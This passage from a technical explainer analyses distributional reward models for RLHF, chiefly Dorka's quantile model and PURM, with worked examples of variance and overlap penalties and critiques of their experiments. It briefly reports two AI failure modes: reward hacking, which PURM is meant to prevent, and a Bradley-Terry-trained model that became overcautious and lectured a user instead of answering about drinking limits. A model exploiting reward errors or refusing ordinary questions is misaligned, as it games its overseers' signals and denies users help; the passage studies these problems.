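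Dorka's method of combining qualities also hides some conflicts between them. The model takes a weighted average of the quantiles, so with equal weights, a response that always scores 0 on one quality and 1 on another gets a combined score of 0.5 with no spread. A true mixture of the two distributions would have peaks at 0 and 1.

The model scored 91.2% on RewardBench, while the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its frozen network scored 83.6%. ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts a single value for each quality, scored 90.8%. ArmoRM also has the ratings and the weighting of qualities, so most of the improvement came with those, and little of it can be due to the quantiles.

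Dorka then trained two language models with reinforcement learning, one to maximise the average predicted reward and the other to maximise the average of −e^(−λr), which penalises low rewards heavily. For a normal distribution, the latter objective ranks responses by the mean minus λ/2 times the variance. The two language models ended with similar average rewards, but the second had higher 5% to 25% quantiles. These figures came from the reward model used in training, so they show that the training achieved its objective but don't show whether people would find fewer of the answers terrible.

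### PURM: a variance from comparisons alone

In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) introduced PURM, a model designed to prevent reward hacking, in which a language model exploits errors in the reward model. PURM outputs a mean and the logarithm of a standard deviation for each response, and learns both from ordinary comparisons.

The loss puts a Bradley-Terry curve on top of two normal distributions. Each response draws a reward from its own distribution, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference z into a probability. PURM's probability that A beats B is the average over all possible draws:

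P(A beats B) = average of 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z is normal with mean μA − μB and variance σA² + σB²

This average has no simple formula, so the training program estimates it by sampling z. It computes each sample as the mean plus the standard deviation times a standard normal draw, so both outputs receive gradients. The loss is the negative logarithm of the average.

Sun and colleagues explain the variance by the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. The curve bends downwards above zero and upwards below it, so spreading out z lowers the average probability when the preferred response leads and raises it when that response trails. For example, increasing the standard deviation of z from 0 to 2 lowers the preferred response's predicted chance of winning from 88% to 78% if it leads by 2, and raises it from 12% to 22% if it trails by 2. As with the Case III loss, training therefore shrinks the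 variance after right predictions and enlarges it after wrong ones, whether or not people disagree.

In practice, the data barely determine the unit of PURM's scores, even though the Bradley-Terry curve adds a fixed amount of noise. By the approximation that Zhou and colleagues use for the same kind of average, doubling every mean and replacing every σ² with 4σ² + 3.8 leaves the predictions almost unchanged. But this change can reverse a ranking by μ − σ. Suppose one answer has a mean of 1 and a σ of 1, and another has a mean of 0.3 and a σ close to 0. The second answer ranks higher before the change (0.3 against 0), and the first ranks higher after it (−0.8 against −1.4). The predicted chance that the first beats the second is about 64% in both cases.

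### A penalty on overlap

Sun and colleagues do not use σ as their penalty. They argue that a response with a wide distribution can still be a clear case if its mean is far from everyone else's. They measure how much two distributions overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for identical distributions and near 0 for well-separated ones:

BC = √( 2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²) ) × exp( −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)) )

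A response's uncertainty u is the average overlap between its distribution and those of other responses, including responses to other prompts. During reinforcement learning, the program stores the distributions of up to a million recent responses to compute u. The final reward is μ − λu, with λ set to 10.

This penalty can favour a large variance. If the ten responses in the opening example were the whole pool, the erratic one would overlap with each rival by 0.77, while the rivals would overlap completely with one another. The erratic response would score −7.7 and each rival −9.5, so the erratic response would be chosen under PURM's penalty but not under a penalty on σ.

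The score also depends on each prompt's zero point, which is undetermined. Suppose every stored response has a mean of 0 and a σ of 1, and two new answers have means of 0 and 0.5 with the same σ. The better answer scores higher (−9.2 against −10). Subtracting 3 from both new means does not change the predicted choice between the two answers, but the worse one now scores higher (−6.2 against −7.1) because it overlaps less with the pool. The penalty is smaller for unusually bad responses as well as unusually good ones. Real pools are more varied, which weakens the effect but does not remove its cause.

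### What PURM achieved

Sun and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four preference datasets. Ranking responses by mean reward alone, PURM was right 84.2% of the time on RewardBench, compared with 82.9% for Bradley-Terry and 84.8% for the average of five Bradley-Terry models.

The PURM paper tested its uncertainty measure by reversing the labels on a growing share of the training pairs. The average overlap, which PURM uses to measure uncertainty, rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the reversed preferences became the majority. It was also higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on RewardBench's chat questions. Two rival methods, which measure uncertainty by the spread between several models or several output layers, showed neither pattern.

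The reversal test doesn't isolate the learned variances. Random reversals shrink the gaps between the means, and at a reversal rate of one half the best-fitting gap is zero. Average overlap would therefore rise and fall in the same way if σ were fixed at 1 for every response. Neither test included people who disagreed about particular responses.

They then used each reward model to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, with the PPO algorithm. GPT-4o-mini judged Qwen's answers against GPT-4o's. Before this training, Qwen won 14.6% of the comparisons.

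| Reward model | Training steps before the peak | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 640 | 49.1% |
| Five Bradley-Terry models, average reward | 896 | 47.0% |
| Five Bradley-Terry models, lowest reward | 896 | 50.3% |
| Five Bradley-Terry models, average minus a variance penalty | 896 | 47.8% |
| BRME (several output layers) | 832 | 40.7% |
| RRM (extra training pairs to remove misleading cues) | 576 | 49.2% |
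| PURM with the overlap penalty | 960 | 54.7% |

The language model trained with PURM improved for longer and reached the highest win rate. The one trained with a Bradley-Terry reward model became overcautious. When a user asked how much alcohol they could drink per day, its response was a lecture on why the question was inappropriate, while the PURM-trained model's response discussed recommended limits.

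Without the penalty (λ = 0), PURM did about as well as Bradley-Terry, so learning a variance helped little until it was used in the reward. Penalising σ directly worked less well than penalising overlap, though Sun and colleagues do not report tuning λ separately for σ. Setting λ to 50 prevented the language model from learning a stable strategy.

A comparison that applies the same penalty to an ordinary Bradley-Terry model is missing. If σ were the same for all responses, u would depend only on the mean, and the penalty would still reshape the reward by discouraging values near the middle of the pool. The comparison would show how much of the improvement came from this reshaping and how much from the learned variances.

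### When the variance adds little

Other researchers have also found that a second output makes little difference by itself. Evan Frick's master's thesis at the University of California, Berkeley, *Reward Modeling for Human Preferences* (2025), included a reward model with a normal distribution for each response. Fang and colleagues report that it performed about as well as Bradley-Terry, as did their own model without anchors. They also say that Frick discussed the identification problem only briefly.

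Fang and colleagues found one possible reason. Without anchors, the predicted mean r and standard deviation s were strongly correlated, so s added little information beyond r. Suppose s rises by exactly k for every unit of r. Ranking by r − λs then gives the same order as ranking by r if λk is below 1, and the opposite order if it is above 1. If s falls as r rises, the order never changes. The penalty can make finer distinctions only to the extent that s varies among responses with similar means. Adding anchors weakened the correlation between r and s.

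### Flagging errors or respecting disagreement?

Modelling variance can improve choices even when people agree. For example, a reward model might score ten answers that everyone considers equally good. Its error is about 1 unit for nine of them and about 3 for the tenth, which is in an unfamiliar style. If the errors are normal and independent, the theorem of Evans and colleagues applies, and the unfamiliar answer gets the highest predicted reward 31% of the time, compared with about 8% for each of the others. With 63 familiar answers instead of nine, the figures are 22% and about 1%.

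Selecting the highest reward thus favours the responses whose rewards the model estimates least reliably, and policy optimisation favours them much more strongly. A variance that identifies these responses is useful, regardless of what we can learn from it about people. Zhou and colleagues interpret σ as such a variance.

The average quality of the chosen responses helps distinguish this benefit from respect for disagreement. If the predicted means were correct, choosing the response with the highest mean would maximize this average, so no penalty could raise it. In the opening example, when the erratic response has a mean of 0.5, the penalty lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.2 but also reduces the share of people who value the chosen response below −2 from 20% to 1.4%.

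If a variance penalty raises the average score, it must be correcting errors in the estimated means, at least by the judge's scores. Fang and colleagues found such a rise in the average UltraRM score when they ranked responses by a low quantile. PURM's higher win rate has a similar explanation. Both studies used a single model as the judge, so neither could have detected a benefit to a dissatisfied minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues' jailbreak test comes closer to detecting one, but they had built the conflict into the labels.

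A better experiment would choose responses with and without the penalty and ask several people to rate each one against fixed standards. If the penalty helps by correcting the reward model's errors, it should raise the average rating, including on mathematics problems, where ratings depend little on taste. This benefit should shrink as the model gets more relevant training data. If the penalty helps by respecting disagreement between people, it should reduce the number of very low ratings, even if the average stays the same or falls slightly, and this benefit should persist however much data the model has. The experiment should also test a penalty based on the spread between several Bradley-Terry models, which can identify uncertain predictions without estimating a variance for each response.
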